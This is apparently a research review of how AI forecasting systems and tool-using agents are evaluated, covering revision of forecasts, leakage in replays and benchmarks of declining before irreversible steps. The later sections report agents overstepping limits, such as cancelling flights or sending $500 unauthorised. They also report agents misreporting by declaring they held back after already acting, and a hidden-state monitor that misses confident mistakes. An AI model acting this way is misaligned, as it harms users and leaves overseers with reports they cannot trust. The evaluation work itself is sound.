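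In its July post, the institute partly answers these objections. It acknowledges that the human forecasts are old and the extrapolation is weak, and it promises a new superforecaster round, updated dataset questions and questions with numerical answers for fall 2026. The planned changes do not include teams or revisable forecasts. Good Judgment says that another round like the last would only produce human forecasts that go out of date again, and proposes a competition with continuous updating on questions chosen by real decision makers.

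FutureEval already avoids some of the problems, because its Pros answer the same questions as the bots, at about the same time, and can discuss them. The gap between Pros and bots was still close to zero in both 2026 seasons, which makes it harder to attribute the ForecastBench result entirely to an old human baseline. *Not So Fast* mentions that Metaculus' Pros had led the bots "by a large margin", but this describes the results up to mid-2025, not the two seasons since. FutureEval doesn't test Good Judgment's point about updating, because its questions close long before most of the relevant news arrives.

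### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the platform's most popular tournament for people. Bots may enter but cannot win prizes. The current season runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, with new questions every week (Metaculus, 2026). Metaculus scores forecasters on their performance relative to everyone else, averaged over time.

Metaculus has entered its own bots, which use simple prompts. In the spring 2026 Cup, the best of these ranked 33rd out of 1,130 participants. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was in that group, and it finished in the group's lower half. Most of its success against the full field may have come from answering nearly every question, which takes a bot little effort.

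More elaborate bots have done much better. Preseen's came third in the spring Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, de Neufville counted five bots in the top ten, including the leader:

| Place | Forecaster | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 588 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533 |

By November, Alexander (2026) had cited ForecastBench and the Cup in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters equalled or beat top human performance. The evidence that they equalled it is stronger than the evidence that they beat it. In the summer FutureEval tournament, where the best-documented human forecasters took part, individual Pros still held the top four places. De Neufville himself compares the Cup placings to exhibition results, because the tournament was not designed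 as a controlled comparison of people and machines.

### How much of a Cup score comes from revising?

A bot can rank higher in the Cup than in FutureEval without being unusually good at revising its forecasts. The bot laertes, for example, led the summer Cup in August but was not among the top ten in the spring FutureEval tournament. Its owner may have improved it between the two seasons, and the tournaments had different questions and opponents. In the Cup, a bot can also follow the crowd's forecast once it becomes visible, and it can gain by joining more questions, and joining them sooner, than people with jobs have time to do. Any of these could explain the change in rank.

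A separate calculation for each question would be more informative. For someone who forecasts from the opening day, the time-averaged score is the sum of two parts:

- the score the first forecast would have received if it had stood unchanged until the close
- the average change in score due to later revisions

Suppose a question stays open for 20 days and resolves Yes. One bot opens at 60%, moves to 80% after five days, and reaches 95% after fifteen. Its average Brier score is 0.061, where lower is better. Its opening forecast alone would have scored 0.16, so revising improved the score by 0.099. Another bot opens at 75% and never changes its answer, for a score of 0.0625. The two finish almost level, although just over half of the first bot's advantage over a coin flip comes from its revisions and all of the second bot's comes from its opening judgment. (A coin flip scores 0.25.)

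The Cup's placings show only total scores. Someone with the full record of forecasts could calculate, over hundreds of questions, how much of each bot's score came from its first forecasts and how much from revising them, but would still need to find out where the revisions came from. A bot that moved to the crowd's latest figure every morning would show a large gain from revising without having read any news. Comparing each bot with a hypothetical one that made the same first forecast and then copied the crowd would show whether the real bot's own revisions added anything.

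An organiser could avoid much of this difficulty by entering the same bot twice, running one copy once per question and the other every day, and hiding the crowd's forecast from both. The difference between their scores would measure the value of updating, including the extra searches. The Market Pulse series would suit this test because, unlike FutureEval, it requires bots to keep updating numerical forecasts for as long as a question is open, according to Metaculus's guide for the summer 2026 season.

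### Trading as a middle case

A system that trades on a prediction market can sell a contract it has bought, but only at the current price. Suppose it estimates that an event is 70% likely and pays 60 cents for a contract that will pay $1 if the event happens. News then lowers its estimate to 40% and the market price to 40 cents. If it sells, it loses 20 cents, plus fees. The purchase is a compensable action, in the terms used earlier, because the system can sell the contract but cannot recover the loss. A time-averaged score works in a similar way, because a revision improves the scores for the remaining days and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

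Trading also removes the reward for copying the market price. A system that always agrees with the price has no reason to trade, and if it does trade, it can expect to lose the fees. It has to know something the price does not yet reflect to make money. Profit is an imperfect measure of judgment, because it also depends on how much the system stakes, how many contracts are available at a given price, and how quickly it reacts to announcements.

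Most reports of large profits are hard to assess. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Alexander believes him. If every price were fair, any strategy would have at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this before running out of money, so luck would be a poor explanation if the trader had been chosen in advance. But people hear about traders because they have won, and a market with many thousands of customers may produce a few such stories by chance. Even if the profit reflects skill, the story does not show whether the AI made good initial forecasts, revised them well, or was faster than other traders.

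A full list of trades would help to separate these, because an evaluator could compare the actual profit with what the system would have made by holding each opening position until the outcome was known. In the example, selling at 40 cents saves 40 cents if the event doesn't happen and gives up 60 cents if it does. If the true probability is now 40%, the average gain from selling is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0. A correct revision therefore earns nothing on average if the market has already made it. Under a time-averaged Brier score, the same change from 70% to 40% would improve the forecaster's expected score for every remaining day, even if everyone else had already made it.

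## Replay experiments: do models improve by revising?

To measure how much a system gains by revising, a researcher needs its first forecast, its later ones, and the news that arrived in between. Live tournaments rarely supply all three. In a *replay*, a kind of backtest, the system receives old news in the order it appeared and can change its forecasts as it reads. One run produces both a first-day forecast and a revised one. The researcher can also repeat the run with another model, or with some of the news left out.

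### Three months of news, a day at a time

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the period from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026. Language models wrote 330 questions, such as who would be sworn in as Nepal's next prime minister, from Al Jazeera reports. All the questions were open from the first day and resolved on various dates from 1 January onwards. An agent could search about 7.1 million news articles, and the simulation added another 244,000 as the days passed. The agent could submit or change forecasts at any time, and it chose when to move to the next day. When a question resolved, the agent learned the answer and its score.

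The questions came without a list of options. An agent named up to five possible answers, gave each a probability p, and received a score of

1 − Σ (p − y)²,

where y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other, and the sum includes the correct answer even if the agent did not name it. The rule is proper, and higher is better. Certainty in the right answer scores 1, making no forecast scores 0, and certainty in a wrong answer scores −1. In one forecast on the Nepal question, GPT-5.5 gave 34% to Balendra Shah, the correct answer, and 18%, 12%, 8% and 5% to four other people. That forecast scores 0.51. It would have scored −0.17 if the post had gone to someone not on the list.

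Goel and colleagues told the agents to maximise the sum of their daily scores, which rewards good early forecasts as well as prompt revision. In their main results, they instead report the average score of the forecasts standing on each day of the simulation. Once a question resolves, the score of its last forecast stays in the average. The first day's average is therefore an early spot score, and the final day's is a last-forecast score.

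### First-day scores and final scores

The researchers ran five models, each in the coding software recommended for it. On the first day, only GPT-5.5 scored above zero, and the other four scored lower than they would have by submitting nothing.

| Model | First-day score | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Above zero | Improved throughout and finished first |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Below zero | Improved and finished second |
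| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below zero | Improved substantially, but stayed below zero |
| GLM 5.1 | Below zero | Did not clearly improve, and stayed below zero |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | Below zero | Got worse |

At the end, GPT-5.5's most probable answer was correct on 25% of the questions. This is better than it sounds, because the agents had to come up with their own answers and many of the questions were hard. Goel and colleagues compared the final answers of the four best models and found that none of the models answered correctly on 229 questions, while all four did on 33.

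Revising affected the lower-ranked models but did not change the leader. DeepSeek started well behind GLM and closed the gap by revising, so anyone who saw only the first-day scores would have underrated it. Qwen's most probable answers became more accurate over the run, but its probability score fell because it became too confident in its existing forecasts.

A model that starts badly has more room to improve, so the size of its improvement is a poor measure of how well it revises. Goel and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which every model started from Qwen's first-day forecasts. GPT-5.5, Opus and DeepSeek then improved by similar amounts, GLM improved less, and Qwen hardly improved. This suggests GPT-5.5 led the main test largely because its own first-day forecasts were better.

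None of the five agents got the inherited forecasts' scores back up to zero, although the simulation kept reporting that they were negative. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents stayed anchored to the bad forecasts. However, the researchers' instructions may have contributed. The prompt they used with their own software told agents not to redo a forecast from scratch, and to change it only when they found specific new evidence. An agent that followed this advice would have left a bad inherited forecast alone until relevant news appeared.

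### What the news was worth

Goel and colleagues also varied what GPT-5.5 could read and when it had to answer:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Revises daily, but receives no news after the first day | 17.9% |
| Revises daily as news arrives | 24.8% |
| Answers each question once, a day before it resolves | 31.2% |

The arriving news raised accuracy by about seven percentage points. An agent that answered only once, late and with no earlier forecast to revise, apparently scored another six points higher. Goel and colleagues treat this difference as a sign of inefficient revision. But the agent that answered once could also concentrate on a single question, while the one that revised daily had to divide its attention among as many as 330. The single late answers were also more often right without having a significantly better probability score.

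The run without new articles is the best evidence that revising is not useful in itself. The agent kept changing its forecasts, mostly by becoming more confident in what it already believed, and its score eventually fell below zero. It would have scored higher if it had kept its first-day forecasts.

Performance also depended on the software around the model, which developers call a *harness*. The researchers built one that kept separate notes on each question, listed the questions due to resolve the next day, and made the agent update its notes before moving on. With this harness, models that had started below zero finished above zero, and GLM and Qwen improved during the run. All three models the researchers tested without the ability to keep notes did worse. A model's gain from revising in FutureSim therefore partly reflects how well its harness prompts it to revise.

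### How revising failed

In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen submitted forecasts on the first day and then advanced the calendar to the end without revising them. Goel and colleagues added instructions that encouraged both models to update, so the published results show how these models revise after a reminder.

GLM made the fewest updates of the five models. It was also cautious, giving more than 50% probability to only 3.7% of its wrong answers, but it missed much of the useful information in the news. GPT-5.5 was overconfident, giving at least 50% probability to 27.4% of its wrong final answers and at least 75% to 9.1%. Qwen made forecasts on only 36.7% of the questions. DeepSeek revised nearly everything, which helped, but it often gave answers such as "no new appointment" that lowered its score.

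The agents also tended to treat their own notes as established fact, so a guess written down in January could become a premise in February and lead to a confident mistake. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) traced an example in *ForecastGym*. They saved results from four web search services every two days for 150 prediction-market questions open in September 2026, then replayed them to several models. One question was whether Norway's central bank would raise interest rates, which it did. All four of the main models kept notes that stressed softer inflation, and their forecasts drifted down while the market's rose.

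### Revising a forecast or starting again

A system can make a better forecast at a later date without revision in the usual sense, by judging the question afresh without using its old answer. *Forecast-Dojo* tests both approaches by having 12 models forecast each of 230 past events from the prediction market Polymarket on several dates. The models either started from nothing every time or received a notebook they had written on the previous date. The Brier score used here sums the squared errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

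| Forecaster | First third of the event | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| Models with no search | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Models with search, starting again each time | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Models with search and a notebook | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| Market price | 0.597 | 0.438 |

The models improved as news accumulated, but carrying their earlier views forward in a notebook did not help. The notebook improved the overall score for six models and worsened it for the other six. It did clearly cut the cost of a forecast, by a median of 24% among the five proprietary models. The market improved two and a half times as much as the models did, so the models were further behind it at the end than at the beginning.

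These figures probably overstate what a model would gain over an ordinary period. The researchers favoured dates when the market had moved or the press had published a lot, and most of the models' gains came at such moments. The average Brier score improved by 0.071 between dates with the most new evidence and by 0.007 between dates with the least.

Tao and colleagues found no such improvement. Their models' scores stayed roughly flat as the event approached. The questions ran for two weeks at most, which may have left too little time for informative news to appear. The market scored better than the models throughout. On the last date before the event, it had a Brier score of 0.176 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and the four main models scored between 0.217 and 0.244.

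The main obstacle seems to be finding the news. Tao and colleagues asked a language model that knew the outcomes to examine the 111 cases in which the models trailed the market most. It attributed almost three times as much of the gap to public information the models had not seen as to information they had misread. One question about an album, for example, depended on sales data that the search services had not indexed. The models also misread some of what they found. When asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week, every model read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but three still put the chance at 43% to 60%, while the market put it at 6%.

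*Forecast-Dojo* supports the same conclusion. Models that recorded more of the newly published evidence tended to improve more from the first date to the last (a correlation of 0.74). The number of searches was less strongly correlated with improvement (0.31). With only 12 models, neither correlation is precise.

Models can also revise before they submit anything. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), an agent recorded its probability repeatedly while it researched a question. On 229 ForecastBench questions, one version's average Brier score improved from 0.200 at the first record to 0.160 at the last. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built an agent that updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence as it searches. It had the best overall score among the agents he compared on 400 past ForecastBench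 cases. In both studies, revising during research helped the agent produce a better fixed forecast. Neither result shows that the agent would notice a relevant report published after it submitted that forecast.

### Too little movement or too much

A model can revise a forecast in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared models' revisions with those of the Metaculus crowd. They used yes-or-no questions with at least 100 human forecasts, and treated a new comment under a question as a sign that something had happened. They searched for articles from the week before each comment and kept the one most similar to it, which gave them 1,613 pairs of questions and articles.

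Each model forecast the question twice, first as of the day it was posted and then as of the day of the article, with the title and headline in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the crowd's between the same dates. They tested six small models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The best one matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) 35% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When the researchers asked the models directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model reached 49%. Adding all the earlier news items made the two larger reasoning models worse, and adding the crowd's forecast to the prompt made no measurable difference.

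Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond far too weakly to new evidence. Their method probably exaggerates the problem. The crowd's change reflects everything that happened between the two dates, while in the main test the model saw one headline. The models also had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a change of five percentage points, although the researchers give a move from 60% to 65% as an example of a good revision. Even the smallest movement by the crowd counted, so a model that sensibly stayed at 6 out of 10 was marked wrong if the crowd moved by one percentage point. The tests also used small models from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

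Studies in other settings have found both errors:

| Study | New information | Comparison | Size of revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | One headline | Change in the crowd's forecast | Too small |
| Tao and colleagues, model keeps notes | Search results every two days | Change in the market price | 76% of the market's |
| Tao and colleagues, model keeps nothing | The same | The same | 124% of the market's |
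| *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) | Next value in a series of numbers | Errors in the revised forecasts | Too large |
| Akke and colleagues | Results of laboratory experiments | Rational updating | Too large |

The two rows from ForecastGym use the same model and the same search results, so the difference comes from the information the model kept from earlier forecasts. Without its earlier answer, the model produced a new estimate each time, and random variation between the estimates looked like revision. These changes went in the market's direction only half the time, compared with 59% when the model kept notes. Notes also improved the time-averaged Brier score slightly, from 0.237 to 0.228.

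The type of evidence may matter too. The models that overreacted mostly received new measurements, while those that underreacted had to work out what a news story implied. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* had the model Qwen3-32B forecast a series of numbers, as people had done in an earlier experiment. Like the people, the model overreacted most when shocks to the series faded quickly. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that giving models recent news articles improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because the models relied on rumours or gave too much weight to the latest report.

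A forecaster who learns less than the market should also move less, as the movement test implies. Tao and colleagues' models missed much of what the traders knew, so their revisions, 76% as large as the market's, could have been about right for the evidence they had. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) provides clearer evidence of excessive caution. Its models had news sources and the market's prices in their prompts, yet their forecasts seldom came as close to 100% as the market's did, even for events that the market priced as nearly certain and that then happened.

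### Do frequent updates make people accurate?

The expectation that models should frequently revise their forecasts comes partly from research on people. Goel and colleagues cite Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015), who studied superforecasters, and Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020), who found that people who update in frequent, small steps are better forecasters. Goel and colleagues say this updating leads to accuracy, but the association could have other explanations.

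Diligence may partly explain why people who update often forecast more accurately. People who return to a question every few days probably also read more before their first forecast and choose questions they understand. Their first forecasts would then be better, and their frequent updates would reflect their ability as much as improve it. Small updates could likewise reflect a good first forecast, because someone who starts near the right answer has less to correct.

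The scoring rule can also create part of the association between frequent updating and better scores, since a time-averaged score favours people who follow the news over equally good judges who forecast once and never update. Comparing the first forecasts of frequent and infrequent updaters would show whether the frequent updaters also had better initial judgment. A stronger test would randomly assign people to revisit their questions daily or monthly, with access to the same news.

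Replays make it easy to test whether models improve by revising, and FutureSim's results suggest that information matters more than the number of revisions. Revising helped GPT-5.5 when news arrived and hurt it when none did. DeepSeek and Opus took a similar number of actions, but Opus performed much better. Augenblick and Rabin found that people can also revise too much. A developer who simply instructs a model to update more often might therefore make its forecasts worse.

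### Leaked knowledge of the future

These experiments are invalid if the system has access to what happened next. Such leaks affect fixed and revised forecasts differently. If a model learned about an event in training, its first-day score will be too high. If it finds the result through a faulty search halfway through the replay, its forecast will jump to near-certainty and it will seem very good at revising.

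Paleka and colleagues, two of whom also worked on FutureSim, describe several ways this happens. One is that the choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 uses only questions that have already resolved, and one asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the date of the test can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

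Search engines are another source of leaks. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and a search engine ranks old pages using what people have since found important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got unusually many results about American politics, although the attack on the US Capitol that gave the date its political meaning happened in 2021.

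Tao and colleagues measured the effect of such leaks by repeating the original searches after 60 of their questions had settled, with each service's date filter switched on. The results effectively revealed the outcome for 43% of the questions with one service, 60% with another and 92% with a third. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 with the third service's filtered results and 0.224 with results the researchers had saved before the outcome. Leaks in a replay can therefore make a mediocre forecaster look far better than the market.

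Goel and colleagues encountered the same problem while building FutureSim. On the simulated date of 30 January, an agent searched for the favourites in an Olympic ski race. The search returned a page dated 9 January that already listed the medallists from 8 February. The researchers replaced live search with stored copies of news articles, which nobody can edit later, and blocked the agent's access to the web and to any article published after the simulated date. The model that ranks the search results finished training in mid-2025, so later events cannot affect its rankings.

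They also checked when each answer could first be inferred. One discarded question asked which country a health agency would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles in April 2026. The agency named Mexico in January, but GPT-5.5 with web search judged that earlier reports had made the answer clear by November 2025, so a model could have answered correctly without forecasting.

Even with these defences, FutureSim relies mainly on the date when developers say a model's training data ends. Paleka and colleagues warn that the real date can be a few months later, and that only a model's release date is a strict limit. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, after more than a third of FutureSim's questions had resolved. There is no sign that the model's training data included the answers, and its poor first-day score suggests that the data included few, if any. ForecastGym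 avoids this problem because its four main models were all public before its questions opened.

The other weakness comes from writing questions after the event. Paleka and colleagues point out that newspapers report appointments, attacks and election results far more often than days on which nothing happened. A question based on a report of an appointment almost always has a name as its answer. This may partly explain why DeepSeek lost points for answering "no new appointment", which could be a sensible forecast before anyone knows whether there will be one.

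### Matching the dates in comparisons with people

Even without leaks, a comparison with human forecasters can mislead if the two sides' scores account for time differently. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues had a system forecast each question on several dates and weighted every date equally. Metaculus and INFER, two of the platforms that supplied human forecasts, instead weight each forecast by how long it stands. The researchers did not know this when they designed the comparison.

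Suppose a question is open from day 1 to day 81, and a system forecasts it on days 1, 3, 9 and 27, with Brier scores of 0.24, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.08. The plain average is 0.17. But the last forecast stands for 54 of the 80 days and the first for only two, so the time-weighted average is 0.11. Equal weighting makes this system look worse because most of its forecasts come early, when the question is hardest. Halawi and his colleagues expected the gap between their system and the human crowd to shrink a bit if later dates got more weight. The change would be modest if the crowd's forecasts also improved over time.

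Spacing the dates evenly would have removed most of the difference in weighting, but it would have leaked information about the outcomes. To divide the time a question was open into equal parts, a researcher has to know when it resolved, and a system given the dates could infer this. For example, if the question is whether something will happen by December and the last forecast date is in March, the event has probably happened.

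Timing can matter more when one side stops forecasting long before the other. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared language models with prices on the prediction market Manifold for 208 questions. The average of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, 2.7 times the final market price's 0.098. However, the market kept updating until each question closed, while the models' knowledge ended with their training data. The ratio fell to 2.0 when the models were compared with the market's price at the latest of their training cutoffs.

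## Agent benchmarks: acting, waiting or declining before an irreversible step

A forecaster in a replay can correct a mistake the next simulated day, but an agent that cancels a flight may not be able to undo it. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then accurately told the user that the rebooking had failed. By then the user had lost the original flight.

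### Errors that the final result hides

An evaluator who reads only the final message might give the agent credit for reporting the problem. Checking the final state of the booking system would reveal the missing reservation, but this method can miss errors too. In the same tests, three models ordered a $5 million bank transfer that they should have declined. The transfer failed only because the simulated account held too little money, so the balance never changed and a check of the final state would have found nothing wrong.

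Repeated actions can also escape notice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that renews a subscription for $1,200 and loses its connection before the confirmation arrives. If it tries again, it charges the customer twice but can still report truthfully that the subscription is active. In tests with two small Llama models, agents completed 83.5% of runs without a fault. When the researchers repeated those successful runs and suppressed a confirmation, agents recovered correctly in only 46.7%. Agents that simply retried caused duplicate effects in 53% of all their trials.

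To find such errors, an evaluator has to examine the record of tool calls and identify the *committing action*, the call that changes something outside the agent.

### One task in two versions

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, AgentAbstain, contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task changes a single element of the request, the data or the tools, so that the agent should decline or ask a question. The problem is visible before execution in 166 pairs; in the other 97, the agent can discover it only by using its tools.

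The benchmark uses a program to search the tool-call record for the committing action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A language model, which doesn't see the record, judges whether the agent declines in its final message. About half the pairs ask the agent to change something, and for these both checks must agree. An agent that should decline passes only if it takes no committing action and either refuses or asks for clarification. The other pairs ask only for a report, so the language model's judgment decides the result.

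One of the paper's examples is a request to clean up a temporary folder in which some files carry the label "CRITICAL, DO NOT DELETE". Suppose that the folder in the paired version contains only ordinary leftovers. Four agents would score as follows:

| Agent's behaviour | Ordinary files | Labelled files | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deletes | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Always declines | Fail | Pass | Fail |
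| Reads the labels, then decides | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Deletes, then reads the labels and says it should not proceed | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A judge who saw only the messages could give the last two agents full marks. The tool-call record separates them.

Pairing also stops an agent from scoring well by refusing everything. Such an agent would get half of the individual tasks right but none of the pairs. An agent that acts at random with probability p on either version passes both halves of a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

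Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* how an unpaired test could mislead. They gave 36 models requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, when either one or two reservations matched that name. They then added an instruction to ask the user whenever a description fitted more than one record. When a search returned one reservation and reported that two existed, agents acted in 54% of runs without the instruction and 9% with it. Testing only this case would make the instruction look successful, but would miss that 16 of the models given it acted in at most a quarter of runs even when only one record matched. Only seven models clearly used the instruction to tell the two cases apart.

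### What 17 models did

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, the newest from spring 2026. On average, the models acted correctly more often than they declined correctly:

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should decline | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
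| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

If success on one half of a pair were independent of success on the other, the averages would imply that models get both halves right in about 48% of pairs (0.806 × 0.591). The actual figure is slightly lower, so a model that can do a task is no more likely than one that can't to recognise when it shouldn't.

The two leaders have almost the same paired score, which weights both kinds of error equally, but they make those errors at different rates. Someone deploying an agent to make payments would probably prefer Opus, which declined correctly more often, while someone using it to sort drafts might prefer Gemini. Small differences in score may be due to chance, because each model attempted each task once and the 95% intervals extend about 5.5 percentage points either way.

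Scores varied more with the type of problem. The last column gives the average share of pairs that the 17 models got right:

| Reason to decline | Example | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| *Visible before execution* | | |
| Missing information | Send "the patient's record" without naming the patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous request | "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% |
| Conflicting requirements | Fly out of Paris on the day of arrival there | 33% |
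| High stakes | Post salary details to the company's Slack channel | 36% |
| Unsuitable tools | Send a Slack message using only email tools | 67% |
| *Found during execution* | | |
| Failure of a necessary tool | One of four steps always returns an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says 2 pm and the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
| Newly discovered risk | Files in a temporary folder carry a warning | 55% |

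Some of the low scores may reflect debatable tasks. For example, a traveller could reasonably want to leave Paris on the day of arrival. Language models generated the benchmark, but three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged at least 94% of them well designed. Debatable tasks therefore probably don't explain most of the failures.

When the problem emerged during execution, 74% of the agents that failed to decline had already received the relevant evidence from a tool, so not looking for information doesn't explain most of these failures either.

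Agents also showed little extra caution when a task would change something. On tasks they should have declined, they did so in their final messages in 63% of cases when the user had asked for a change and 62% when the user had asked for a report. This comparison can't isolate the effect of irreversibility because the two groups contain different tasks and because AgentAbstain treats every change as a committing action, even if it is easy to undo.

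### Acting first and declining afterwards

Each run in which the agent should have declined had one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Took no committing action and declined in the message | 59.9% |
| Took no committing action but did not decline in the message | 17.8% |
| Neither held back nor declined | 19.7% |
| Took the committing action and then declined in the message | 2.6% |

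The last group, which Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention, contains 115 runs. Of these, 98 came from tasks that asked for a change, making up about 4% of all runs on such tasks. The share was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. Across all 17 models, about one in 14 messages that declined a change came from an agent that had already acted.

The other 17 runs counted as passes even though the agent had taken an action it should have avoided, because they came from tasks that asked only for a report, where the judge decides alone.

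Seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Better searching might have prevented those cancellations, but not the transfers by GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which each sent $500 without authorisation after reporting that a required verification tool was missing.

Post-hoc abstention, in which an agent abstains only after it has already acted, is much less common than simply going ahead. But a supervisor who reads only the agent's messages is especially likely to miss it, and the message may even tell the user that the agent held back.

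### Can a monitor see that an agent has settled?

The tool-call record shows a bad action only after the agent has attempted it. A monitor that could detect an agent settling too early on one interpretation might prompt a review before the agent acts. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this early commitment in a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

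They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require combining several documents. The model attempted each question ten times, with some randomness in its choices. At each step it wrote a thought, took an action such as a search, and read the result. Mehta and Datta recorded the hidden state h at the end of the model's output at step four, and measured its similarity across runs:

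similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j.

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Ten runs give 45 pairs, and if their average cosine is close to 1, the model has reached nearly the same internal state each time, which the researchers call representational commitment.

They then checked whether similar states led to similar behaviour. They measured variability mainly by dividing the standard deviation of the number of steps by the average, so runs of 12 and 13 steps count as more stable than runs of 5 and 25. Questions with more similar states had less variable runs, with a correlation of −0.35. Two other models and another question set produced the same pattern.

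High similarity is evidence of stability, but not of correctness. On 62 questions the model was usually right, and on 21 it was usually wrong but kept giving the same answer. Average similarity was 0.903 in the first group and 0.932 in the second, with considerable overlap. A monitor that treated high similarity as a sign of good judgment would approve many confident mistakes.

Similar hidden states may also just mean that the runs read the same documents. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted stable behaviour better than hidden states did (a correlation of −0.63), and the hidden states added no significant information once the researchers accounted for that overlap. On hard questions, the relationship between similarity and stability disappeared.

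Mehta and Datta also tried to change how firmly the model settled. After the same first steps, some runs received an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy, some received neutral filler of the same length, and some continued as usual:

| Condition | Variability in number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral filler | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

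Variability was 28% lower with the instruction than with the filler, but accuracy did not improve significantly. More than half of the difference in variability was due to the filler runs being more variable than ordinary runs. Variability was 15% lower with the instruction than in ordinary runs, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Despite its title, the study doesn't show that any agent committed too soon. Showing that would require evidence that an agent settled on an answer and then ignored information that should have changed it. The agents also took no irreversible actions, since they only searched and answered questions.

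The method might still help decide which cases need more attention. With three partial runs per question, a monitor could rank a variable question above a stable one about 81% of the time. For an agent with access to a bank account, a monitor could use this method only while the agent was reading and planning, because running the payment step three times could make the payment three times.

### Looking further, asking and undoing

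An AgentAbstain task ends when the agent asks a question, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent uses the answer well. Other benchmarks cover more of this process. Zhao and colleagues note that search agents in InteractComp rarely asked about ambiguous queries, and that leading models in CAR-bench had consistent success rates below 50% on ambiguous requests because they acted too early.

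Their own experiment tests whether agents look further before an action that the tool describes as permanent. They varied what a search returned and recorded how often agents acted:

| Matching records | What the search returns | 36 earlier models | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | One record, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
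| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newer models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) always opened the second record when the search reported one, and then did not act. This is a clear improvement on most earlier models, but it covers only one kind of ambiguity.

The newer models did no better than earlier ones when the search gave no sign of a second record. This is unavoidable in one sense, because Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read is the same in two situations, it must be equally likely to act in both before asking a question. Baron and Hershey defend judging a decision by the information available at the time, and by that standard the fault in such cases lies with the search tool.

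Such a fault can still cause harm. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the lookup returned the added customer first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newer ones did so in about a fifth. A lookup that required a matching street address prevented this when the user knew the address and gave it truthfully. With that lookup, the agents completed about as many tasks as they had before the second customer was added.

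Asking also helps only if the answer can resolve the uncertainty. The two newer models made 14 changes to the wrong account after questioning whether it was the right one. None of these changes followed an answer that could distinguish the customers, and ten followed an answer that could not.

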